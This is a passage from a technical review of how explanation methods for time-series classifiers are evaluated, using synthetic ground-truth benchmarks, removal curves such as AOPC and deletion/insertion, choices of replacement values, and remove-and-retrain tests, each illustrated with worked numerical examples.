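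The last row shows the remedy Ismail and colleagues propose, which scores time points and channels separately. It masks each time point and adds up how much the whole explanation changes. For the time points with a large change, it does the same for each channel, then multiplies the two results. This helped on both datasets. The maps also improved when a convolutional network read the same data as an image, or when the series was rearranged into a single channel. Both results suggest that the methods struggle when time and channels are mixed, although Ismail and colleagues leave the mathematical reason open.

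Masking SmoothGrad's top inputs lowered the accuracy faster than masking Deep SHAP's, yet SmoothGrad had the lower AUPRC on both datasets. Ismail and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their experiments and concluded that a steep fall in accuracy does not prove that a method found the right inputs. The set of inputs labeled important could also be wrong, if the network relied on inputs outside it. Or the test may have masked more inputs for SmoothGrad, since a method with evenly spread scores needs more of them to reach a given share of the total relevance.

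### What the networks could have learned instead

Turbé and colleagues raised two objections to this benchmark. The first is that a network can learn a fixed shift in value without using time, for example by computing the mean of the whole sample.

With independent Gaussian noise and a box of 875 inputs (35%), the shift moves the overall mean to +.35 in one class and −.35 in the other. The mean of 2,500 noise values has a standard deviation of only .02, so the classes are 35 standard deviations apart. Even with 100 informative inputs, the class means would be +.04 and −.04, and the sign of a sample's mean would give the right class 97.7% of the time. A model could therefore pass the 95% accuracy bar using the mean alone, even with all the time points shuffled.

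The objection doesn't apply to one of the two position-based arrangements, which gives each class its own fixed time window, so a network has to register when the shift occurs. But many real tasks depend on the shape or rhythm of a signal, and a benchmark built mostly on shifts in value may not show how explanations perform on those tasks.

Their other objection is that the network might use only part of the planted evidence, or information outside it. Ismail and colleagues had recognised the first possibility, which is partly why they masked inputs and checked the accuracy. But the error could be large. In the example with 875 informative inputs, a model that averaged only nine of them would be right 99.9% of the time. A perfectly faithful explanation of this model would give those nine inputs equal positive scores and every other input zero. That explanation would have an AUROC of .505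 and an average precision of .357 against the full mask, compared with .5 and about .35 for a random order.

A trained network would probably spread its weight over many more inputs than that. But training does not force it to use all 875, and its accuracy would not show how many it used. Some explanations that scored poorly in the 2020 benchmark may therefore have described their networks correctly. The tendency to highlight every channel at an informative time point is harder to justify this way, because it gives high scores to inputs with no information about the class.

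### A signal that needs time

Turbé and colleagues designed a replacement in which the class depends on frequency. Each sample has six channels of 500 time points, spaced 2 milliseconds apart. Every channel contains a slow background sine wave with a frequency between 2 and 5. In two randomly chosen channels, they add a faster sine wave that lasts 100 time points and starts at a random time. They draw its frequency from between 10 and 50, separately for each channel. Each of the other four channels has a one-half probability of containing a square wave in the same frequency range.

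The class is 1 if the two added sine waves have frequencies that sum to 60 or more, and 0 otherwise. Frequencies of 22 and 41 give class 1, while 22 and 35 give class 0. A sine wave spends about as much time above its midline as below it, so the sample mean is of little use. The network has to measure how quickly the values change and combine information from two channels. Since the waves' positions vary between samples, it can't rely on a fixed channel or time window.

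A mask for this dataset marks 200 of the 3,000 inputs. The objection about partial use applies to it too, though less strongly. If the frequencies are whole numbers and equally likely, a model that measured only one of the two waves could be right at most 75% of the time. An accuracy well above 75% therefore proves that the model uses both waves. The accuracies in the 2020 benchmark could not show as much.

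The network may not use all of each wave. Even the slowest added wave, at 10 cycles per second, completes a full cycle in 50 time points, so half of each wave may be enough to estimate the frequency. If a network used only half of each wave, a faithful explanation that gave every other input a score of zero would have an AUROC of .75 and an average precision of .533. The network may also use inputs outside the mask. The values just before and after a wave help to locate its edges, and the square waves can affect the output if the network sometimes confuses them with sine waves.

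Turbé and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison by using AUCS̃top and F1S̃, which need no mask. Anyone who computes an AUROC or AUPRC on the paper's dataset makes the assumption they criticised.

### What competes with the evidence

Newer benchmarks vary what surrounds the planted signal. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that cuts a series into short patches and adds up their contributions, so its explanation is part of the prediction. They tested it on four synthetic datasets with four channels, 128 time points and three classes. The planted signal is one or two patterns of 16 time points, such as a triangle or a burst of fast oscillation, in channels that depend on the class.

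*Localized-Context* has one such pattern, and *Composition-Context* has one in each half of the series. Both also have a weak offset along the entire last channel. This offset differs between the classes but is not in the mask. *Distractor* has two class patterns and a conspicuous pattern unrelated to the class, and *Multi-Distractor* has three of these unrelated patterns. The table gives the AUPRC for some of the explanation methods, including FIT, which perturbs the inputs.

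| Explanation | Localized-Context | Composition-Context | Distractor | Multi-Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .199 | .389 | .392 | .396 |
| Gradient | .148 | .317 | .512 | .492 |
| Integrated Gradients | .256 | .458 | .734 | .657 |
| FIT | .353 | .510 | .578 | .589 |
| AnchorMoE | .584 | .643 | .799 | .746 |

FIT beats Integrated Gradients on the two datasets with an offset but loses to it on the two with distractors. A benchmark with only offsets or only distractors would have given a misleading comparison of the two methods.

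The distractor datasets have the better masks, since an irrelevant pattern carries no information about the class. Leaving the offset unmarked is questionable because it does carry such information. Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether an explanation concentrates its scores on the compact pattern instead of spreading them over the background, but a faithful explanation would have to spread them if the network classified the series partly by the offset.

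This can happen even when the offset is small. The noise has a standard deviation of .18, so its average over 128 time points has a standard deviation of about .016. If the offsets of two classes differed by .1, their averages would be about six standard deviations apart. The plain gradient scores below random on both of these datasets. This might be because it reflects real use of the unmarked offset, but the AUPRC alone is not enough to tell.

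AnchorMoE's high scores also need careful interpretation. Xie and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be faithful even when the model relies on background noise. A score against the mask therefore depends on both whether the model relies on the planted patterns and whether the explanation shows this. A high score is a good result for a classifier, but it doesn't give a clean comparison of explanation methods.

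The shape of the planted evidence can also favour a method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups channels that vary together, splits time where the data change, and computes one Shapley value for each resulting block. The paper's synthetic series have 12 channels and 100 time points, divided into four channel groups and five time segments. One or two of the 20 blocks determine the target, and one version adds correlated but irrelevant blocks.

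Kim and Park counted the inputs that were both selected and true, then divided by the number that were selected, true or both. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged .403, compared with .324 for the next best method and about .08 for the other four. They acknowledge that this test may favour their method, because the true inputs come in the kind of blocks that it looks for.

The advantage could be large. If the blocks are of equal size, each covers 3 channels and 20 time points, or 60 inputs. A method that scores only whole time points would have to select all 12 channels at each one. Even if it found the right 20 time points, it would select 240 inputs, of which only 60 are true, for an overlap of .25. The result does show that GroupSegment-SHAP can recover such blocks, but the methods might rank differently if the evidence moved gradually between channels or depended on single time points.

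### Evidence without a location

Some evidence is spread over the whole series. Suppose one class of series oscillates slowly from start to finish and the other oscillates quickly. Every time step contributes to the frequency, so a mask would have to mark them all as important. Precision would then be 1 for any ranking, and the AUROC would be undefined because there would be no irrelevant steps to compare with. Turbé and colleagues avoid this problem by confining the important frequencies to waves that cover only a short part of the series.

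Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi call such properties latent features in *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), which extends their workshop paper *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*. In the workshop paper, they simulated series whose class depended on either a region in time or a latent property, such as the dominant frequency or trend. They applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME to recurrent and convolutional networks. The methods failed systematically when the class depended on a latent property.

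The failure matters in medicine, where clinicians often interpret brain recordings by their frequencies. The later paper also includes real maintenance data with known latent patterns. Schröder and colleagues think Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT could be redesigned to score latent features, but these methods currently score only the inputs they receive.

A map over time can accurately show how each value affects the output without showing a user that the network measures frequency. This failure differs from ranking the wrong steps first. A mask could help if the explanation scored frequencies instead of time points, since the experimenter would know which frequencies determine the class. A mask can't help with ordinary time-point scores, because the task has no correct order of time points.

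### Checking the mask against the model

The network must at least have high test accuracy. A network that performs at chance has probably not learned the planted rule, so there is no reason to expect its explanation to match the mask. Ismail and colleagues therefore required accuracy above 95%, and Xie and colleagues scored only samples that the network classified correctly. Accuracy is most informative when the experimenter has worked out how accurate a network could be by using a shortcut. For example, a network that reads only one sine wave can reach at most 75%.

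Corrupting the marked and unmarked steps separately gives more direct evidence. Replacing all the unmarked steps with fresh background should leave the accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing all the marked steps should reduce it to chance. In *Localized-Context*, for example, one could replace the class pattern with noise and leave the offset in place. If the three classes are equally common and the accuracy stays well above one third, the network can use the offset, so the mask is incomplete.

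The replacement values have to look like normal background. This is easy with independent Gaussian noise, where a fresh draw is as typical as the value it replaces. In an autoregressive series, a new value also has to fit its neighbours, or the network will receive an input unlike its training data.

Passing both tests shows that the marked steps contain the evidence the network needs, but some of them may be unnecessary. Corrupting half of the marked steps at a time can reveal this. If accuracy does not drop whichever half is corrupted, the evidence is redundant, although the network may still use both halves when both are available.

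The best remedy is to plant less spare evidence, as Ismail and colleagues did with their small boxes. In the Gaussian example, suppose only nine inputs carried the shift instead of 875. A model that averaged all nine would still be right 99.9% of the time, but one that averaged only four would drop to 97.7%. Measuring accuracy on a large enough test set would then show whether the network uses nearly all the inputs in the mask.

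## Scoring a ranking by removing steps

Removal tests need no mask, and nearly all versions follow the same procedure:

1. Sort the steps by relevance score.
2. Corrupt the highest-ranked step, or the highest-ranked block of steps.
3. Run the model again and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Keep those steps corrupted, corrupt the next ones, and continue up to a chosen share of the input.
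5. Plot the outputs as a curve, reduce the curve to one number, and average that number over many inputs.

In the ten-step example, the ranking shared by A and B gives outputs of .80, .40, .16 and .08, after which the output stays the same. C ranks the irrelevant step 8 second, so its outputs are .80, .40, .40, .16 and .08. The output falls faster for A and B because their ranking is better.

The versions differ in where they stop, how many steps they corrupt at a time and which output they record. The replacement values also affect the result, but in the worked numbers below they are assumed only to remove a step's information.

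### The area over the curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for image classifiers. They replace the most relevant region of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, then the next most relevant, and so on. If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the output after k removals and L is the total number of removals, then

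AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

averaged over all images. Higher is better. With three removals, A gets (0 + .40 + .64 + .72)/4 = .44 and C gets (0 + .40 + .40 + .64)/4 = .36.

Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. They compared three explanation methods with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three photo collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, did best on all three. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on one collection. The network used there had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspect that this made its gradients unreliable.

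In an appendix, they also removed regions starting from the bottom of the ranking. With a good ranking, this second curve stays high until near the end, so the average gap between the two curves should be large. Turbé and colleagues' F1S̃ also combines the curves for the top and bottom of the ranking.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and takes the area under this deletion curve. A smaller area indicates a better ranking. The deletion area contains the same information as an AOPC over the whole image, because it measures the output that remains after the loss measured by AOPC.

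Their insertion curve starts from an uninformative image and restores the pixels in order, highest ranked first. If the ranking is good, the probability recovers quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Insertion produces the same inputs as bottom-first removal, in reverse order. With A's ranking, inserting the top two steps gives an input with its original values at steps 3 and 4 and replacements everywhere else. Corrupting the other eight steps from the bottom up gives the same input. This holds only if both curves use the same replacements. *RISE* uses different ones, starting insertion from a blurred image and filling in a constant colour for deletion.

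If the steps contribute independently, insertion gives no information that deletion doesn't. After any number of steps in the ten-step example, the deletion and insertion outputs add up to .88, so a ranking that does better on one test does better on the other by the same amount. The two tests can disagree when steps interact. Suppose steps 3 and 4 carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. The insertion curve then reaches its maximum after the first of the two is inserted, wherever the ranking puts the other. The deletion curve falls only once both are removed, so deletion penalises a ranking that puts one of them near the bottom. If the model needs both steps, insertion penalises that ranking instead, because the output falls when either step is removed but recovers only when both are inserted.

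*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early stages stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the original. It also observes that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion.

*TimeREISE* (2022) ran both tests on time series, starting insertion from a series of mean values. The explanation method it introduces did best on deletion, but noisy, spiky gradient maps were better suited to insertion. The top steps in such maps are spread over the whole series, so restoring them may give the network a rough outline of the signal early. A paper that reports only one of the two tests may therefore favour one style of map.

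### AUC Difference

For time series, AUC Difference is the insertion area minus the deletion area. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) take the replacement values from an opposing class. They average the series in each class and choose the average for which the model gives the lowest probability of the class it predicted for the explained series. Deletion replaces a few steps of the explained series at a time with values from this average. Insertion starts from the average and restores the original values a few steps at a time.

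Both halves of AUC Difference use the same replacements, so it is the gap between the top-first and bottom-first curves that Samek and colleagues described in 2015, apart from a small difference in the divisor. The table shows the scores for the ten-step example, with the trapezoidal rule used for the last three rows.

| Score | A and B | C | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, three removals | .440 | .360 | .108 |
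| AOPC, ten removals | .618 | .589 | .360 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | .156 | .188 | .440 |
| Insertion area | .724 | .692 | .440 |
| AUC Difference | .568 | .504 | 0 |

A perfect ranking gets only .568 here, although the highest possible AUC Difference is 1. A score close to 1 would require a model that gives the original series a probability of one, gives the opposing average a probability of zero, and depends on very few steps. A low score can therefore be due to the model as much as to the explanation.

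Papadeas and colleagues rank the steps by absolute score, which can penalize an explanation for a correct negative score. Corrupting a step that counts against the predicted class raises the output. If an explanation correctly gives such a step a score of −.40, the step is removed early, and the deletion curve is worse than if the explanation had scored it at zero. Turbé and colleagues avoid this by leaving out steps without a positive score, but Papadeas and colleagues point out that corrupting only the steps with positive scores may not change the prediction much.

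### Removing the top words or keeping only them

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Agreement with these marks shows only that an explanation is plausible, so they added two removal scores for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then

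comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the selected words should weaken the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because those words should support the prediction on their own. To test a ranking, r can be its top k words. With k = 2 in the ten-step example, A has a comprehensiveness of .64 and a sufficiency of .08, while C has .40 and .32.

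Both scores rank A higher, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In an invented example, a model gives a film review an .80 probability of being negative. With the words "awful", "dreadful" and "slow" all removed, the probability is .10. Either "awful" or "dreadful" adds .50, but both together add no more than one alone. "Slow" adds .20.

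| Selected words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0 | .20 |
| slow | .20 | .50 |
| awful, dreadful | .50 | .20 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "slow" above "awful", because the model can still make its prediction without "awful" as long as "dreadful" remains. Sufficiency ranks "awful" higher, because that word alone supports most of the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such scores needs to be justified by how people will use the explanation. Comprehensiveness suits someone who wants to know which words would have to be removed to change the prediction, while sufficiency suits someone who wants a short extract that supports it.

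Each score uses a single cut-off, so the order of the words within the selection doesn't affect it. Later papers often average over all cut-offs but keep the same names. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC from the top of the ranking and sufficiency as the AOPC from the bottom. In the ten-step example, A's sufficiency is .08 under the single-cut-off definition with k = 2, and .112 under the AOPC definition.

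### Comparing one model with another

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores between models, for example to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. They show that these comparisons can mislead because the best and worst possible scores depend on the model.

They start with two linear models that each read four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of .2, .3, .1 and .4, and the second has weights of 0, .1, .7 and .2. The right explanation of each model is its list of weights. This perfect explanation gets an AOPC of .75 for the first model and .90 for the second, simply because the second relies mostly on one input. (Edin and colleagues leave out the zero term at k = 0 and divide by the number of inputs.)

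Interactions between inputs also change the limits. Two further models add .7 for one pair of inputs and .3 for another. The OR model adds each amount if at least one input in the pair is present, and the AND model adds it only if both are. The last column shows where an AOPC of .70 would fall between each model's limits, on a scale from 0 (lowest possible score) to 1 (highest).

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Position of .70 |
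|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | .50 | .75 | .80 |
| Second linear model | .35 | .90 | .64 |
| OR model | .325 | .60 | out of reach |
| AND model | .65 | .925 | .18 |

The proposed remedy is to report this position instead of the raw score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The formula above follows the paper's algorithm. The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. In the ten-step example, A scores 1 and C scores .944.

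Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Edin and colleagues tried every possible removal order for texts of up to 12 words, which at 12 words means about 479 million orders. The number of model runs could be much smaller, since the output depends only on which words are missing, and 12 words have 4,096 subsets. For longer texts, they used beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising partial orders one word at a time. With five partial orders, the search took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor for a text of 100 word pieces and about ten minutes for one of 512. For models trained on one news dataset, the limits didn't settle until the search used 1,000 partial orders, possibly because some words matter only when others are gone too.

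The limits also varied widely in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around .3 for one model and .8 for another, so a score of .25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues then tested twelve models and eight explanation methods, and compared their rankings before and after normalisation. The rank correlation ranged from .25 to 1 for models on the longer texts, depending on the dataset and score, and from .81 to .99 for explanation methods.

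For one model and one input, normalisation applies the same linear rescaling to every method's score, so it can't change the order of the methods. It can change the methods' average scores over many inputs, because an input with a narrow range between its limits counts for more. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever a comparison involves several models or asks whether a single score is good. They consider it unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, though they acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

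### Where the curve stops

Like AUROC, a score computed from the whole curve depends on the entire order, so it gives little weight to mistakes near the top of a long ranking. In the earlier invented series of 3,000 steps, an explanation ranks 30 irrelevant steps ahead of the only three that matter. Its deletion curve has the same shape as a perfect one but starts to fall 30 steps later, which is 1% of the horizontal axis. The deletion area is therefore worse by only 1% of the total fall in output.

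Stopping early puts more weight on the top. C's AOPC is 18% below A's after three removals but only 5% below after ten. Ngai and Rudzicz (2022), in *Doctor XAvIer*, build an early stop into their score, the N-AUC. They drop features in order of absolute score, plot the model's accuracy, and stop at 20%:

N-AUC = area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 20% / (20 × highest accuracy).

The highest accuracy is the maximum over the curves of all the explanation methods in the comparison. Lower is better.

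Their model predicts diagnoses from 549 features, including symptoms mentioned in doctor-patient conversations. It is not a sequence model, but the score works the same way for time points. Integrated Gradients had a lower N-AUC than Shapley values in all seven diagnostic categories (for ADHD, .48 against .77). Each category contained only 3 to 20 conversations, so the individual figures are uncertain.

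The 20% limit comes from the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects, and Ngai and Rudzicz call it an estimate. With 549 features, the limit covers about 110, and a method gets no credit for ordering the rest correctly. In the ten-step example, the curve would stop after two steps, so C would get the same score even if it ranked step 7 last.

The AOPC is worth plotting for several stopping points, because it can fall as more steps are removed. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) found that it rose over the first 10 to 20 removals and then dipped. The paper attributes the dip to less important pixels diluting the average, but dilution alone can't explain it, because each term in the AOPC is the total drop in the output so far. The average can fall only if the output partly recovers. A dip suggests that later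 removals took away evidence against the class, or that the replacement values created new evidence for it.

### Step size and recorded output

Removing several steps at a time takes fewer model runs, but the score then doesn't depend on the order of steps within each block. If we corrupted four steps at a time in the ten-step example, A and C would get identical scores, because both have steps 3, 4, 7 and 8 in the first block. Papadeas and colleagues replace 4% of the series at each stage, which is six time points in their shortest series (150 points) and about 190 in their longest (4,767 points). A test with such large blocks can show that an explanation found the right region, but not that it ordered the points within that region correctly.

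The score also depends on what the vertical axis measures. *RISE* and AUC Difference use the probability of the predicted class, while *TimeREISE* and the N-AUC use accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips. In the ten-step model, corrupting step 3 lowers the probability from .80 to .40, which flips the prediction if there are two classes. This happens at the first removal for both A and C, and the prediction never flips back, so both rankings get the same score under accuracy. Averaging over many inputs helps because their predictions flip at different stages, but accuracy still doesn't reflect any loss of confidence that leaves the prediction unchanged.

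Many two-class networks compute an internal score s and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). When the probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in s can change it very little. For example, if corrupting a step halves s from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from .99995 to .993. Recording s avoids this problem, although its scale differs between models.

### Two scores called AUP

In the Dynamask paper, AUP is the area under the precision curve, which requires a ground-truth mask. Other papers use AUP for the area under a perturbation curve, which can be computed without one. For example, in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (April 2026), Saleh and Tabatabaei set the highest-ranked joint positions in recordings of human movement to zero and measure how much the model's confidence drops.

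Their method averages SHAP scores over neighbouring frames. It had an AUP of .91, compared with .89 for ordinary SHAP and .82 for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method from image analysis. With less smoothing, however, its AUP was .85, worse than ordinary SHAP.

Dynamask's AUP of .88 can't be compared with these figures. Even perturbation scores can differ in whether a higher or lower area is better. Saleh and Tabatabaei count a higher area as better, so their curve presumably plots the loss of confidence. In *RISE*, a lower area is better because the deletion curve plots the probability that remains.

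### Testing explanations of forecasts

A forecasting model has no predicted class whose probability could fall, so the designer of a removal test must decide how large a change in the forecast counts, and in which direction. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, August 2026) counts changes in either direction. It explains forecasts from MOMENT, a network that in this setup reads 512 past time points and predicts the next 72. For each of these 72 horizons, the explanation ranks the latest 128 input time points, called lags.

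The test replaces the k highest-ranked lags with the average of their channel. If ŷ is the original forecast and ŷ′ is the new one, a horizon passes if

|ŷ′ − ŷ| / (|ŷ| + ε) ≥ α and |ŷ′ − ŷ| ≥ γ × control change.

The control change comes from replacing random and bottom-ranked lags. γ is greater than 1, and ε prevents division by zero. The first condition requires the top lags to have a noticeable effect, and the second requires them to matter more than the others. The pass rate is the share of horizons that meet both conditions. Li and colleagues abbreviate it as FPR, which usually means false positive rate. They don't state the values of k, α or γ, so it is hard to tell how strict the test was. The first condition is also easier to meet when the original forecast is close to zero.

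The table shows pass rates as percentages. TimeSHAP adapts Shapley values to sequences. Li and colleagues' proposed method, semantic flow, uses changes in the network's internal representation as the input window moves forward.

| Method | ETTh1 (industrial) | Exchange (finance) | ILI (epidemiology) | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
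| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

Attention passed less often than a random order on two of the four datasets. The gaps are small, about three of the 72 horizons on Exchange and one on ILI, so the safer conclusion is that attention was no better than random on these datasets, not that it was worse.

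Attention does better on AOPC, scoring higher than the random order on all four datasets (e.g. .122 against .056 on Exchange). But Li and colleagues also subtract the AOPC for bottom-first removal, and this gap is negative for attention on every dataset except ILI, meaning that replacing the lags attention ranked lowest changed the forecast more than replacing those it ranked highest. One possible reason is that attention weights vary smoothly over time, so both ends of the ranking contain runs of neighbouring lags. Replacing a whole run may disturb a forecast more than replacing scattered points, even if those lags are not especially important.

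The success of semantic flow needs a similar check. In the printed formula, each lag's score is a running total of non-negative terms, so the scores can only increase along the sequence of lags. The ranking is therefore the same for every series and horizon, whatever the network has learned. The paper's example map concentrates on recent lags, which suggests that the fixed order is most recent first. If the software follows the formula, an order set in advance had the best pass rate, or tied for it, on three of the four datasets. A most-recent-first baseline would test this, as a baseline that always chose the centre did for the pointing game on images.

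## What to put in place of a removed step

Most networks expect an input of a fixed length, so a removal test overwrites steps instead of deleting them, and the model processes the new values like any others. In the ten-step example, corrupting step 3 lowers the output from .80 to .40. If the output falls because the model has lost the evidence at step 3, the drop fairly measures how much the step mattered. But the output could also fall because the new value creates a jump unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this difference between the training inputs and the corrupted inputs distribution shift.

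Comparing the explanation with a random order only partly corrects for distribution shift, because overwriting some steps disturbs the model more than overwriting others. For example, replacing the tip of a tall peak with zero creates a much bigger jump than replacing a value already near zero. An explanation that ranked the steps by the size of their values could therefore beat a random order without reflecting what the model uses.

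### Five kinds of replacement

Zero is the easiest replacement for a removed step. In raw units it can be an impossible value, such as for a living patient's blood pressure. If the experimenter has standardised each series to an average of zero, it is the series mean, which is at least an ordinary value. Either way, a step that already has the replacement value doesn't change, so the test can't show that the step matters.

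Random noise avoids long flat stretches, but it makes a smooth signal rough, and the result varies from one draw to the next. Neighbouring values keep the signal smooth but may leave the evidence in place. For example, if we replace the peak of a sine wave that repeats every 50 time points with the average of its two neighbours, the new value is 99% of the old one. Even for a wave that repeats every 10 points, it is 81%. The model's output would hardly change, even though the wave might be all that the model uses.

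AUC Difference replaces a removed step with values from another class. These values come from real data, but they add evidence for the other class as well as removing evidence for the predicted one.

Any of these replacements can look like evidence for a class. Suppose a model classifies engine recordings. Healthy engines give a smooth signal, and faulty ones give the same signal with a short burst of rapid vibration.

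| Replacement | Faulty series, burst overwritten | Healthy series, any stretch overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or means | looks healthy | still looks healthy |
| Noise | may still look faulty | may look faulty |
| Neighbouring values | looks healthy | still looks healthy |
| Values from the other class | looks healthy | looks faulty if they include a burst |

When removed steps are filled with noise, a perfect explanation of the faulty series could score poorly, because one rough stretch replaces another. The healthy series is even harder to test, because the evidence that the engine is healthy is the absence of a burst anywhere, and overwriting a few steps can't remove that. The output falls only if the replacement adds something that looks like a burst, and then it falls no matter which steps are replaced.

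The replacement value can also favour an explanation method that uses the same value. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns no importance to a step whose value is zero, and a test that overwrites steps with zeros will always find that step unimportant too, because overwriting it leaves the input unchanged. Papadeas and colleagues found a similar interaction between the test's replacement values and SHAP's background values.

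### Retraining without the removed steps

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR overwrites the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures how much worse the new model performs. Because the new model is trained on images with overwritten pixels, such pixels in the test images are no longer outside its training distribution.

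Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained model may not use the same features as the original. Networks trained on data from the same distribution tend to resemble each other, but ROAR changes the distribution by corrupting the training data. In their view, ROAR mainly reveals properties of the dataset, such as how redundant its information is.

Redundancy can lead ROAR to score the wrong explanation higher. Suppose steps 3 and 4 always carry the same signal and the original model uses only step 3. A faithful explanation ranks step 3 first and gives every other step a score of zero. After ROAR removes step 3, the retrained model learns to use step 4 and is as accurate as the original. An explanation that ranks steps 3 and 4 first and second scores better because accuracy drops once both are removed, even though the original model never used step 4.

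Some researchers still retrain the model after removing steps. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that adds up contributions from short segments of a series, so it produces its own relevance scores. To compare these scores with those of other methods on real data, they keep the highest-ranked time points, set the rest to zero in both the training and test sets, and retrain. They repeat this, keeping a larger share of time points each time, and take the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

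They average the results of retraining four types of network: a convolutional network, a transformer, TimeSliver itself and COLOR, a model originally designed for protein sequences. They do this because how well a network trains on partly masked series depends on how the series are masked, so a single architecture might unfairly favour some explanations. The table gives the area up to the point where 20% of the time points are visible. TimeX++ is an earlier explanation method for time series, and FordA is a dataset for diagnosing machine faults.

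| Method | Animal sounds | Sleep EEG | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9.06 | 9.33 | 8.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.34 | 14.24 | 14.76 |
| TimeX++ | 11.20 | 11.84 | 13.83 |
| TimeSliver | 11.35 | 14.52 | 14.99 |

TimeSliver ranks first on all three datasets, but by at most about 2%. Integrated Gradients is a close second on two of them and worse than random on the third, animal sounds.

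Using four networks makes the result depend less on how one architecture handles zeros, but it also makes the test less specific to the model being explained. Most of the methods explained the convolutional network, while three of the four retrained networks were of other types. The test therefore measures how useful the selected time points are to new networks. In the example with duplicate steps, keeping only step 4 would get a perfect score.

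Retraining also lets a network learn from the positions of the zeros. For example, an explanation might always rank the first time point highest when the model predicts class A and the last one highest when it predicts class B. If only the top-ranked value is kept, a new network could recover nearly all of the model's predictions from that value's position, even if the model used neither end of the series.

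In two of these experiments, the networks were more accurate on partly masked series than on complete ones, which is unusual. TimeSliver's area over the whole curve was 83.99 out of 100 on the EEG data and 93.87 on FordA, so average accuracy on the partly masked series was at least about 84% and 94%. The same four types of network averaged about 73% and 89% when trained on the complete series. Pandey and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the EEG data fell sharply once all the time points were visible, and they attribute this to segments that count against the correct class.

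The positions of the zeros could also have helped the new network. They can't explain the whole gain if the scores were always for the predicted class, because knowing the original model's prediction would make the new network only as accurate as the original. One control would be to retrain on the positions alone, with a one for each visible time point and a zero for each hidden one. Any accuracy above chance would then come from the positions.

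To test the ranking of steps that count against a prediction, Pandey and colleagues set the 2% of time points with the most negative influence to zero, without retraining the model. They then record the change in the logit, the model's score before it is converted to a probability. On the EEG data, the logit for the predicted class rose by .26 with TimeSliver's ranking and .16 with Integrated Gradients, and fell by .11 with a random ranking. On the other two datasets, TimeSliver's ranking changed it by less than .1. These results come from the original model, but they depend on how that model responds to zeros.

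### Training the original model on corrupted inputs

Turbé and colleagues instead prepare the model for the removal test during training. They overwrite blocks of consecutive time steps with noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which matches the scale of their normalised data. Each block covers 1 to 7 steps, and together the blocks cover 0 to 80% of the series. They chose these ranges to match the explanations they had seen, which rarely gave positive scores to more than 80% of the steps. The removal test then uses the same kind of noise.

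Training the model on inputs with randomly placed blocks of noise is a clear improvement on overwriting steps in a model that has never seen noise, and the same model is both explained and tested. A later fall in the score could still be due to distribution shift, although Turbé and colleagues claim it can't be. The explanation chooses where the noise goes in the test, so the corrupted inputs may not look like those in training, where the noise was placed at random.

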